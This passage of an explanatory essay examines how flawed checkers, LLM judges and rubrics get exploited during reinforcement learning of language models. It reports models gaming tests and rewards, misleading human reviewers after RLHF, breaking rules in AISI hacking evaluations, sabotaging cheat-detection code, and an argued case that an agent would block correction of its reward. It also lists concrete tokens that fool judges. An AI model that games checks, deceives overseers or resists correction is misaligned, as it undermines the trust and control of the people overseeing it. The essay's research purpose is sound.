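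p · q̇ > (1 − q) · ṗ

The left side is the rate at which the model loses right answers because wrong ones take up more of the accepted share. The right side is the rate at which it gains right answers because the checker accepts more overall. At the start of the example, q would have to rise 1.8 times as fast as p for correctness to fall. At the end, it would only have to rise about 0.6 times as fast, so the same drift in q does more damage late in training.

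Whether q grows at all depends on how the network's settings connect different answers. Let G be the right answers, H the wrong answers that the checker accepts, and N the rejected answers. For each group, let s be the direction of change in the settings that raises the logarithm of the group's probability fastest. Then q grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

Moya and colleagues call the part before the plus sign leakage. It is positive when the changes that move the model from rejected answers to right ones also favor accepted wrong answers over right ones. For example, if a checker reads only the last two digits of a long number, practice that improves those digits at the expense of the others makes right answers more likely, but it increases the likelihood of wrong answers that pass even more. Leakage can also be negative, in which case learning the task properly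 favors right answers over wrong ones that pass.

The term after the plus sign, the hack bias, is never negative and grows with q. When accepted wrong answers are common, they earn more of the reward, so training pushes harder toward them. This can create a feedback loop, but q need not keep growing, because the directions also change during training.

In the simplest case, there is one question with one answer in each group, and the program adjusts a separate score for each answer. By the condition, q then grows if the accepted wrong answer is already more common than the right one. Moya and colleagues found in a simulation that the outcome similarly depended on where q started. When q started at 10%, reward and correctness both improved. When it started at 30%, correctness improved and then declined, and when it started at 50%, correctness declined throughout.

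### What the training record cannot reveal

Developers can record every question, answer, verdict and update during training, but Moya and colleagues prove that, in general, no analysis of this record can expose the wrong answers.

Two training runs could have the same starting model, questions, checker and random numbers, with every accepted answer right in the first run and some accepted answers wrong in the second. The model gives the same answer to the first question in both runs, and the checker returns the same verdict, so training makes the same update. The same holds at every later step, so the two records match exactly. A program that looks for hacking in these records must therefore reach the same conclusion about both runs. It either raises a false alarm about the first or misses the wrong answers in the second.

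Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong doesn't show which ones, because the record would be the same if different ones were wrong. For the same reason, an adjustment based only on the record can't guarantee fewer accepted wrong answers without also risking the right ones. This limit applies to the common safeguard of penalizing a model for moving too far from the starting model.

The proof rules out a guarantee of detection that would hold for every possible task, but some attempts at detection may still succeed. Anyone who knows Sudoku would notice a grid of fives in the record, but they would be using the rules, which the record doesn't contain. A monitoring program with that knowledge is in effect another checker and can make its own mistakes.

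### Auditing accepted answers

As a remedy, Moya and colleagues propose examining some of the accepted answers to find out whether they are really right. They call each examination an *audit*. Their method then lowers the probability of the answers that failed.

A simple push of this kind could also suppress right answers that resemble the wrong ones, so the researchers remove the part that would change how fast acceptance grows. Accepted answers are either right or wrong, so if their total grows at the same rate as before, any reduction in the wrong ones must come with an equal increase in the right ones.

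The researchers tested the method on a small language model that had to replace each digit in a sequence according to given rules. The checker checked only the last two digits of the answer. Each question contained a hint that ended in the right two digits but was otherwise wrong, so the model could pass by copying it. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mixture of right answers, copied hints and answers that the checker would reject.

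After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test questions, but only 2.2% were right, so q was about 98%. When the researchers added their correction, 97.2% were right if they audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% if they audited each one with a probability of one in four.

This was a favorable test, because the model had one obvious way to cheat and a few audits were enough to reveal it. A real model may make many unrelated mistakes that pass the checker. The method's guarantee also assumes that the audits are accurate and cover every wrong answer the model might give that the checker would accept, and that the checker never rejects a right answer.

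If the checker accepted half of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million training answers, having people audit a quarter of the accepted answers at $50 each would cost about $33 million.

### Random errors

Some checker mistakes do much less harm. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and not on anything else about the answer or the question. On average, a right answer then earns a reward of 1 minus the false-negative rate, and a wrong answer earns a reward equal to the false-positive rate. The difference between them is

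J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

GRPO compares each answer with the average of its group, so J sets the strength of the push toward right answers. (*Checking the Checkers* notes that GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which adds another factor.) J is 0.8 if both error rates are 10% and 0.4 if both are 30%. At 50% the verdicts contain no information, and above that they favor wrong answers. As long as J is positive, random errors weaken the push without changing its direction. The model can't learn which wrong answers will pass, because random errors don't depend on anything in the answer.

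Plesner and colleagues tested this on the short Python problems described earlier. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters and sometimes swapped passes and failures for every answer in a group. A swap flips the sign of every advantage in the group. If it happens with probability r, the average signal is multiplied by 1 − 2r.

With correct results, the model scored 89.0% on new problems. With results reversed in up to 20% of groups, it scored within one point of that. It scored about two points lower at 30% and substantially lower at 40%. The measurements are imprecise, so the true loss at 20% could be nearly three points. Reversing the results of individual answers or individual tests did more harm. Doing so at a rate of 10% lowered the best score by three to five points, although those comparisons rest on only one or two runs each.

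Tolerance of wrong rewards also varies between models. In one study in *Checking the Checkers*, a Qwen model trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of mathematics questions still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% were reversed, although J is still 0.4 at that rate.

A checker can be good enough for training and still give almost no justification for relying on a particular departure from the demonstrations. If it accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones, acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by only 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. If 1 departure in 100 is right, an accepted departure is still almost 98% likely to be wrong. Training can use such a checker because it averages over many verdicts, which a person deciding whether to rely on a single answer can't do.

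Plesner and colleagues drew new checker errors each time, and they say their experiments do not establish robustness to persistent mistakes. A test suite's mistakes are persistent, because a suite that accepts a particular wrong program will accept it every time.

### Errors a learner can trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error directly. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can calculate the right answer and so measure the model's true accuracy. They added one mistake at a time to the checker that supplied the rewards. The table shows how often the trained models were right on new sums.

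| Mistake added to the checker | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | OLMo3, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

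Before training, the models got 20.6% and 16.2% of the sums right, so the "python" rule made them far worse.

The damage came from the behavior that accompanied the rewarded word. Models trained with the "Certainly" rule put the word at the start of an otherwise normal solution. Once every answer contained it, all answers earned the same reward, and the models stopped improving. Models trained with the "python" rule wrote something that looked like a Python program and then made up its output. In one example, the model gave −33.054 for a sum whose answer is 79.637.

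To test this explanation, the researchers first measured, before any training, how well answers containing a given phrase did compared with the model's other answers to the same question. They then trained a separate model for each of many phrases, using a checker that accepted any answer containing that phrase. Training collapsed when the phrase was common and went with bad answers. When it was common and went with good answers, training improved the model, but only up to a point. Rare phrases that went with bad answers did little harm, because the model seldom wrote them and soon wrote them even less.

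The same checker can therefore ruin one learner's training without harming another's. When Egashira and colleagues used the "python" rule on a Qwen model that its developers had already trained to follow instructions, the model never wrote the word during training, so the false-positive rate stayed at zero. The model improved as if the checker were perfect.

A checker that makes fewer mistakes at the start of training can even produce a worse model. The checker that accepted near misses accepted them on both sides of the right answer. The researchers halved the accepted range, so that it covered only answers that were too high or only answers that were too low. This checker made fewer mistakes at first, but models trained with it did worse, probably because it rewarded them for consistently missing in one direction.

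Systematic false negatives were easier to overcome. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that caused the language-detection program to misidentify the language. Both models then improved at arithmetic, though later than with an accurate checker.

Real checkers don't contain planted keywords, but *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in a logic task. A model receives descriptions of trains, some going east and some going west, and must find the rule that separates them, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The checker applies the model's rule to the listed trains and compares the results with the correct labels. Some models passed by listing each train's label, for example "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east". That answer matches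 every example but can't be used to classify a new train.

To detect such answers, the researchers renamed the trains and cars and applied the model's answer again. A rule about red cars still works after the change, but a list of names fails. On the same problems, OpenAI's GPT-5 models and Olmo3, which had been through RLVR, repeatedly gave answers that passed the ordinary check but failed the renaming check. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which had not been through RLVR, never did.

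These answers became more common as the problems got harder, with 40 across all the models on the easier ten levels and 458 on the harder ten. They also increased when a model worked longer. GPT-5 mini gave none at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Some were harder to spot because they were written as a rule, though the rule named individual cars instead of describing them.

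The models also differ in size, age and training data, so this comparison alone can't show that RLVR was responsible. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of the same model, changing only the checker. The copy trained with the ordinary check gave more and more answers that passed it but failed the renaming check, while the copy trained with the renaming check gave almost none. This is good evidence that the checker caused the behavior, though only on one kind of puzzle.

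### Leaky tests that did little damage

The errors in ordinary test suites are not random either, but they don't always spoil training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 short Python problems, with the same amount of training. Zhang rewarded one version using the original tests, about three per problem, and the other using about 105 extra tests per problem. The main analysis was fixed in advance.

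Training with the original tests produced a reward 8.37 points higher than training with the extra tests. Zhang scored both versions of the model on new problems using the extra tests, and they were only 0.20 points apart. The true gap is probably below 0.75. The original tests had exaggerated the model's progress without noticeably harming its ability.

The share of accepted answers that were wrong hardly changed during training. About 14.5% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones in the first quarter of training, and about 15.2% did in the last quarter. Doubling the length of training did not raise the share. Zhang also sampled programs from the untrained models and found most of the same characteristic wrong outputs. This suggests that the models kept making mistakes they already made before training and did not learn to look for gaps in the tests.

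The result does not show that the tests were reliable. About half of the accepted programs that failed the extra tests were actually wrong. In about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program had failed the extra tests, so training pushed the model only toward programs that failed them. A separate analysis suggested that the model improved less on new problems whose original tests were weak, but this pattern was not clear in the two other model families that Zhang tried. All the models were small, and a larger model or a much longer run might exploit more of the tests' weaknesses.

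### Mistakes that many questions share

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, offer an explanation for these opposite results. They start from the gentle update in the opening section, which multiplies the probabilities of answers with the same score by the same number, so their ratio never changes. If, for a given question, one accepted answer in ten is wrong, this update can raise p to 100% but will leave q at 10%.

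Real training differs from this because a single network answers every question, so a change that helps on one question affects the others. Li and colleagues argue that when the checker accepts a particular mistake on one question, training makes that mistake more likely on every question, and when the checker rejects it, training makes it less likely. A mistake that the checker accepts on most questions should therefore spread, and one that it accepts on only a few should fade.

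In one experiment, a tiny network learned 64 multiplication problems. The checker always accepted one wrong answer per problem, so its measured error rate stayed the same throughout, but the number of problems that shared the same wrong answer varied. Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. Training cut this to 2.5% when each wrong answer passed on only one problem, but it ended at 16% on average when the same wrong answer passed on all 64.

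That small increase is uncertain, because the ten runs ended anywhere from 2% to 56%. But when the researchers made each update three times as large, the wrong share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. When they gave every problem its own copy of the network, it no longer mattered how many problems shared a mistake.

The number of mistakes that developers fix can therefore matter less than which ones they fix. In another experiment, the checker accepted one wrong answer shared across problems and a different one for each problem. The model was 98.7% accurate after training when the shared answer was removed, but 90.9% accurate when the same number of separate mistakes was removed instead. With larger updates, the gap was 38 points. The checker's score stayed above 97% in all these runs, so developers could not have used it to tell which repair was better.

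This idea fits much of the evidence. The word "python" earned a reward on every sum, and listing the labels works on every train puzzle, while a wrong program that passes the tests for one Python task is usually useless on the next. The checker that accepted near misses is a harder case, because the accepted wrong answers differed from sum to sum. The idea fits this case only if a shared mistake can be a habit, such as careless arithmetic, as well as an identical answer. Li and colleagues could not test this because their network could give only two-digit answers. Zhang also found that the share of wrong answers stayed level, whereas it fell in the tiny network. Li and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis and have not yet tested it on full-sized language models.

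### Testing the checker before training

Measuring a checker in advance is still useful if developers measure the right thing. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied programs that allow or block requests from AI agents based on ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's level of access. A language model had to explain each decision by naming the features that caused it. The features have only 124,416 combinations, so the researchers could calculate exactly which reasons were relevant.

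When the researchers used this exact score as the reward, the quality of the explanations rose from 0.731 to 0.871 out of 1. They also trained the model with a checker that tested only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision. This checker did not penalize irrelevant features, so the model padded its explanations with them. One late example named eight features when three were enough. The checker's score reached 0.940, while the true score fell to 0.667.

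The researchers had tested each checker beforehand on explanations they had written to be good, incomplete, padded or wrong, and counted how often it preferred the worse of two. The rule that ignored padding preferred the worse one 21% of the time. A checker that looked only at whether the model named the right decision did no better than chance, and it provided no signal for most of training because nearly every answer got the decision right.

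These measurements, together with a short trial run, predicted which kind of failure each checker would produce, but not how severe it would be. The researchers could detect the rule that ignored padding because they had included padded explanations. Designing such tests requires guessing how a learner might cheat. The exact score in this experiment was possible because the task was small enough to calculate completely.

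### How search weakens a license

A checker's rare mistakes matter more as a learner makes more attempts. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer that exploits a flaw in the checker once in 100,000 attempts. A test on 500 of its answers would miss the flaw about 99.5% of the time, but the exploit would appear about 50 times in a training run as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's. If the other 15 answers in its group fail, GRPO gives the exploit an advantage of about +3.9. This large advantage helps the learner retain rare exploits as well as rare discoveries.

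The checker's acceptance therefore gives the weakest justification for departing from human demonstrations where the search for accepted answers has been most intense. Training changes the model specifically to get answers accepted, so the odds rule has to use the checker's false-positive rate for the trained model rather than the original one. *Checking the Checkers* recommends measuring the checker's errors on the model's own answers at both the start and the end of training. The GPT-5 mini results suggest that extra reasoning on a single question can have an effect similar to that of training.

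Search pressure does less harm when the checker has few mistakes to exploit. AlphaDev's complete set of tests would reject any incorrect sorting program, however long the learner practiced. A proof checker is nearly as reliable, provided that the formal statement is right and the search doesn't reach a bug in the kernel.

For other checkers, whether the learner is justified in departing from the demonstrations depends on evidence that training didn't use. Developers can estimate q directly by auditing a random sample of the trained model's accepted answers. If they audit 300 and all are right, q is very probably below 1%, however many answers the model has produced. At $50 each, the audits would cost $15,000, far less than auditing enough answers to correct the training. The estimate applies only to that model on questions like those in the sample.

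Audits stop being independent evidence once developers also train on them. Egashira and colleagues alternated between their faulty checker and an exact one during training. Using the exact checker in one step out of ten repaired most of the damage from the milder mistakes, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the behavior that fooled the faulty checker and learned to combine it with right answers. The faulty checker eventually accepted nearly everything, so its approval did not indicate whether an answer was right.

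The exact checker had no mistakes for the models to find, but a human auditor or a larger test suite will have some. If developers also reward a model for passing those audits, it can learn to pass them without doing the task. Developers therefore need to keep some audits out of both training and the choice between trained models, because picking the model with the best audit score also selects for answers that pass.

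## Tasks without a reliable check

An audit works only if somebody can tell whether an accepted answer is right. Medical advice, essays and summaries of long reports may have no answer key, leaving the judgment of a person or another language model as the only check. Developers train models on such tasks anyway, and the models can learn the judge's mistakes.

### Training on human approval

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model is rewarded for answers with high predicted ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this makes answers better or only more convincing. They used tasks with known answers, which they hid from the reviewers.

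In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 paid reviewers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a Python program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. Reviewers earned more money for correct judgments and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

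| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Reviewers' error rate, before and after | False-positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. In the first, the reviewers ended up wrong more often than chance. They did not put in less effort, since they used the full three minutes on questions before and after training and spent slightly longer on programs afterward.

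The trained model invented more plausible statistics, quoted passages selectively and kept its arguments consistent, whereas the original model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. Its wrong programs were more convoluted, so reviewers relied on a few tests of their own, which the programs often passed. When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, the models misled reviewers far less, which suggests that the reward was the cause.

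The programming result is weaker evidence about approval than the other two. Its reward came from two simple tests that the researchers chose to imitate how reviewers check code, not from a model of human ratings. The study also used small models and strict time limits. Experts given a day would presumably do better, but few developers can pay for that on every training example.

A similar problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that made it flatter users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI attributed this partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had looked good in automated tests and trials with users, although some expert testers had felt that something was off.

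### Language models as judges

Because human reviewers are slow and expensive, developers often use a language model as the judge. *Checking the Checkers* reports results from Cai and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, in which one such judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on MATH-500. A rule-based checker in the same study rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones.

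By the odds rule, when the judge accepts an answer, the odds that it is right increase by a factor of only 0.838/0.336, or about 2.5. Training could tolerate that error rate if the errors were random, but a judge's errors often follow patterns that a model can learn.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered one such pattern when a training run collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). The model had stopped solving problems and wrote only short openers such as "Solution", which the judge accepted. According to *Checking the Checkers*, 94.26% of its outputs had become "Thought Process:".

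The researchers then gave ten empty or nearly empty responses to a range of judges. Each judge could see the question and the right answer. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted three of these responses on a set of general questions.

| Judge | A blank space | A colon | "Thought process:" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 76.8% | 77.2% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 49.7% | 49.2% | 67.0% |
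| GPT-4o | 9.4% | 4.7% | 28.9% |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.3% | 0.4% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

The best judges of the time were much harder to fool, but not consistently. On another set of questions, o1 accepted "Thought process:" 10.8% of the time. Larger judges were not always harder to fool, as the 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge did far worse than the 7-billion-parameter version. Asking judges to reason step by step or to vote did not reliably help, but removing the question from their instructions helped a good deal.

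Zhao and colleagues also trained new judges on 160,000 ordinary examples and 20,000 responses cut off after the first sentence and labeled wrong. These judges accepted almost none of the ten responses and still agreed closely with people on normal answers. A later study, *AdvJudge-Zero*, suggests that such a repair may not last. In its experiments, as *Checking the Checkers* reports, retraining the judge on known tricks prevented every collapse, but a new search found short strings that fooled the retrained judges 8.75% to 31% of the time.

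Adding judges gives less protection than it seems to. The survey also cites Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), in which nine leading models made such similar mistakes that their verdicts were worth about two independent ones.

### Scoring answers with a rubric

A *rubric* divides a vague judgment into smaller ones. For a question about a baby's fever, it might give 5 points for stating when to call a doctor, 3 for naming two warning signs and 2 for not recommending aspirin. A language model checks which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is the share of points earned. An answer that misses only the warning signs scores 0.7.

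Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They compared the judges' verdicts with those of three leading models from different companies. This panel is a better judge but still fallible, since it agreed with human experts only about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

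*Checking the Checkers* gives the weak judge's errors on medical questions as 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives. In the original study, those are shares of all verdicts, and the judge and the panel agreed on the other 82.9%. The odds rule uses the share of unmet criteria that the judge accepted, which must be higher than 10.3%. If 30% of the criteria were really met, for example, the judge accepted about 15% of the unmet ones.

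Those errors grew during training. Every 25 steps, the researchers examined the criteria that the training judge had started to credit. Under the weak judge, the share that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, although the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when it implied something without stating it, or when it covered the right topic without making the required point. For example, an answer that named one warning sign for the baby's fever might get credit for naming two.

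A second problem lies in the rubrics, and a better judge did not solve it. After a model was trained on medical questions with the strong judge, the panel preferred its answers on 85.8% of prompts when scoring with the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when judging without one. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much longer.

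About 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6% depended on an answer being correct or leaving something out. This makes sense because a rubric writer can list the facts an answer should contain but not every way it might mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues note that their evidence for this explanation is correlational, and they ran each training setup only once.

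Rubrics written by a language model can be worse. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives examples in which such a rubric omitted an essential criterion or defined it loosely, so a poor answer earned full reward.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted weaknesses in a judge to learn how quickly a model would find them. They added a bonus of 0.5 to the score of any answer with a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing or self-praise. The model began to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, after 68 to 478 training steps. It found a feature sooner when good answers already tended to contain it, because ordinary training then made the feature more common.

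Exploiting the bonus lowered performance on a set of health questions. The original model scored 42.8, a model trained without a bonus scored 47.4, and a model that earned a bonus for praising itself scored 36.1.

Outside such experiments nobody knows the true score, so researchers compare the training judge with a stronger one. Every 20 steps, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades each response with both judges and checks whether the gap between their scores is growing. A training judge that always scores somewhat too high doesn't cause a false alarm, because it adds the same amount to the gap each time. The method fails if the model learns to fool both judges. *Checking the Checkers* describes a study by Liu and colleagues in which models trained against judges that reason before they decide produced answers that also fooled the stronger judge used for evaluation.

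### What human examples carry that a check leaves out

Demonstrations pass on many habits that aren't in any rubric, such as writing in a way other people can follow. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which practiced without worked examples, mixed languages in its reasoning, and the wrong programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment had fewer of the helper functions that programmers use to keep code readable.

Demonstrations can also teach ordinary caution, such as an electrician's habit of testing a wire before touching it. A careful doctor's written answers leave out claims the doctor isn't sure of, and a model that copies those answers learns to do the same. Practice against a rubric that mostly rewards including claims removes that restraint.

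People also usually complete a task without breaking its rules, but their records contain some cheating, which a learner can pick up by copying them. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, *Countdown-Code*, in which six models first imitated another model's worked solutions, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Without the imitation stage, two of eight models learned to cheat, but their real performance stopped improving and did not collapse.

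By 2026, evaluators often caught leading models breaking explicit rules. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in tests of models' hacking skills, where models may attack some systems but not others. It counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules prohibited, and it did not prompt any model to cheat. AISI used another language model to search the records for violations. That model may have missed some, so AISI treats the counts as minimums.

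The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models cheated and, when testers asked them about it afterward, called it wrong less than half the time. They cheated despite having information about what people wanted. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions for itself.

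Cheating rates vary widely between models. The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published in December 2026, covered 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash, also from Google, in 62.8%. These rates are weak evidence of how often the models cheat in ordinary use, but the spread shows that training capable models does not inevitably lead to frequent cheating.

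Better checks can reduce cheating too. Closing loopholes in the benchmark's tasks cut cheating from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering models' success rate.

### When learning to cheat changes other behavior

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model that learns to fool tests can also misbehave in other ways. They gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the program early with a signal that every test had passed. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on real programming tasks that they knew were vulnerable to such cheating.

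Once the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in situations its training had not covered. It cooperated with people who described harmful aims, and it reasoned about hiding its goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a project to detect this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code about 12% of the time.

Ordinary safety training with chat conversations made the model behave well in similar conversations, but the model still misbehaved on longer tasks with tools. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting worked better. It cheated just as much, but most of its other bad behavior disappeared.

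MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from human writing to associate cheating with other misconduct. Rewarding it for cheating then made it act more like a character who cheats, and permission to cheat broke that association. On this account, the human examples that teach a model not to cheat also help cause other misconduct when a weak check rewards cheating.

The researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat and chose tasks where cheating would work, so their result shows that such spreading can happen, but not how often it happens in normal training. Still, the odds rule can understate the harm of a false positive. It counts a wrongly accepted answer as one mistake, but in training that answer can also affect how the model behaves on tasks unrelated to the checker.

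### Limiting the distance from human behavior

One compromise allows a learner to depart from its teachers but charges it for doing so. The Diplomacy agents used this method to stay compatible with human players. Developers also use it as a safeguard against a faulty reward. Training then maximizes

E[R] − λ · KL(π‖τ)

Here E[R] is the policy's expected reward, π is the policy, τ is the imitation policy and λ sets the price of a departure. The distance between the two policies is the *KL divergence*:

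KL(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) · ln(π(a)/τ(a))

The sum runs over all possible answers a, and the unit is the *nat*. If the imitation policy gives a certain answer 1% of the time, a policy that always gives that answer is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, away from the imitation policy.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that the penalty is a much weaker safeguard in practice than in theory. If τ described people perfectly, a policy that even occasionally did something they never do would receive an infinite penalty. But τ is only a model of people, and it may give some probability to things they would never do.

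Suppose people never cheat in some situation, but the imitation policy gives cheating a probability of 1 in 200 because it has seen too few examples to rule it out. A policy that always cheats is infinitely far from how people actually behave, but its penalty is only ln 200, or about 5.3 nats, because the penalty measures distance from the imitation policy.

Their theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every possible explanation of the recorded behavior and gives simpler ones more weight. If an event has never occurred, the record fits the rule "act as people do", but it also fits "act as people do until that event, then do whatever earns the most reward". The imitator must therefore give the second rule some weight, about 2⁻ⁿ times that of the first if its program is n bits longer.

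A learner can therefore wait for the event and then switch behavior, for a one-time penalty of about n bits. If n is 30, the penalty is about 21 nats, however long the new behavior lasts. More recordings don't raise the penalty unless they cover the event, and the researchers prove that simple new events keep occurring.

Another experiment tested the idea on a real language model. The learner played a teacher in a conversation and was rewarded for how positive the student's replies sounded. The base model Mixtral served as both the student and the imitation policy, and the learner could move at most 10 or 20 nats from the imitation policy over the whole conversation.

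The learner found that it could say nothing, and the student then tended to say nothing back. An empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. With an allowance of 20 nats, the learner used much of it early on to establish the silence, and continuing the silence took almost none. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and preferred the original model 88.7% of the time.

Ten nats corresponds to behavior with a probability of about 1 in 22,000. The researchers doubt that real teachers respond to a student's remarks with repeated silence even that often. They advise developers to limit the total distance over a conversation rather than the average per word, because a longer conversation gives the learner more time to benefit from a single switch.

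Defenders of the penalty can fairly reply that the theorem describes an imitator nobody can build, and that Cohen and colleagues say their experiment doesn't directly confirm the theorem. Silence is also a mild failure, and a tighter limit would have prevented more of it, as the 10-nat runs showed.

But a tight limit also blocks discoveries. Google put the chance of a person playing AlphaGo's move 37 at 1 in 10,000, so a policy certain to play it would be about 9.2 nats from human play, which would use up nearly all of the smaller allowance. The penalty depends on how unusual an action is, not whether it is good. It is also easiest to evade with simple, repetitive behavior, such as a blank answer or a single colon.

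As an alternative, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help. It considers several plausible models of the demonstrators and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models give an action probabilities of 30%, 20% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. When the models disagree, the imitator's probabilities add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability it asks a person what to do.

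If one of the plausible models is right, this imitator never overestimates how likely people are to do something, so a learner that stays close to it also stays close to them. Its requests for help become rarer over time. But nobody knows how to build a good practical version for language models, and the researchers accept that any such limit could hold back a system that would otherwise far surpass people.

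### The dispute over learning from experience

Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* argues that keeping systems close to human data is the wrong aim. In their view, the next large gains will come from agents that act in the world over months or years and learn from the consequences. They accept that such agents give people fewer chances to intervene, and propose rewards that combine measurements with feedback from users.

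For example, a user might ask an agent for help getting fitter. The reward could draw on heart rate, sleep and steps walked, and the user's satisfaction would adjust how these measurements count. If the reward was wrong, people could change it when they noticed the effects. Silver and Sutton illustrate this with an agent that makes paperclips, where people could correct its reward before the agent used up the Earth's resources. They say this does not guarantee perfect alignment between the agent's goals and what people want.

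Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in *"The Era of Experience" Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem* (2025). Byrnes largely agrees that learning from experience will produce the most capable systems, but objects to the proposed rewards. An agent that learns to maximize a measurement gains as much by tampering with the measurement as by achieving the result it stands for. If the reward also depends on user satisfaction, the agent gains by deceiving or manipulating the user.

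The plan to correct the reward later has the same difficulty, because a capable agent would score higher on its current reward by preventing the correction. Byrnes argues that nobody has yet described a reward that would make such an agent care about people even when caring brought it no advantage.

The evidence so far supports both sides. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of ChatGPT within days, which is the kind of correction Silver and Sutton have in mind. But users could see the flattery, and the model had no way to resist its withdrawal. In Wen and colleagues' study, reviewers with money at stake approved wrong answers more often after the model was trained than before.

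The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether people will still notice a bad reward once the agent is good at satisfying it. If a fitness agent persuaded its user to wear the step counter while driving over rough roads, the step count would be high and the user would be content, so nobody would see a reason to complain.
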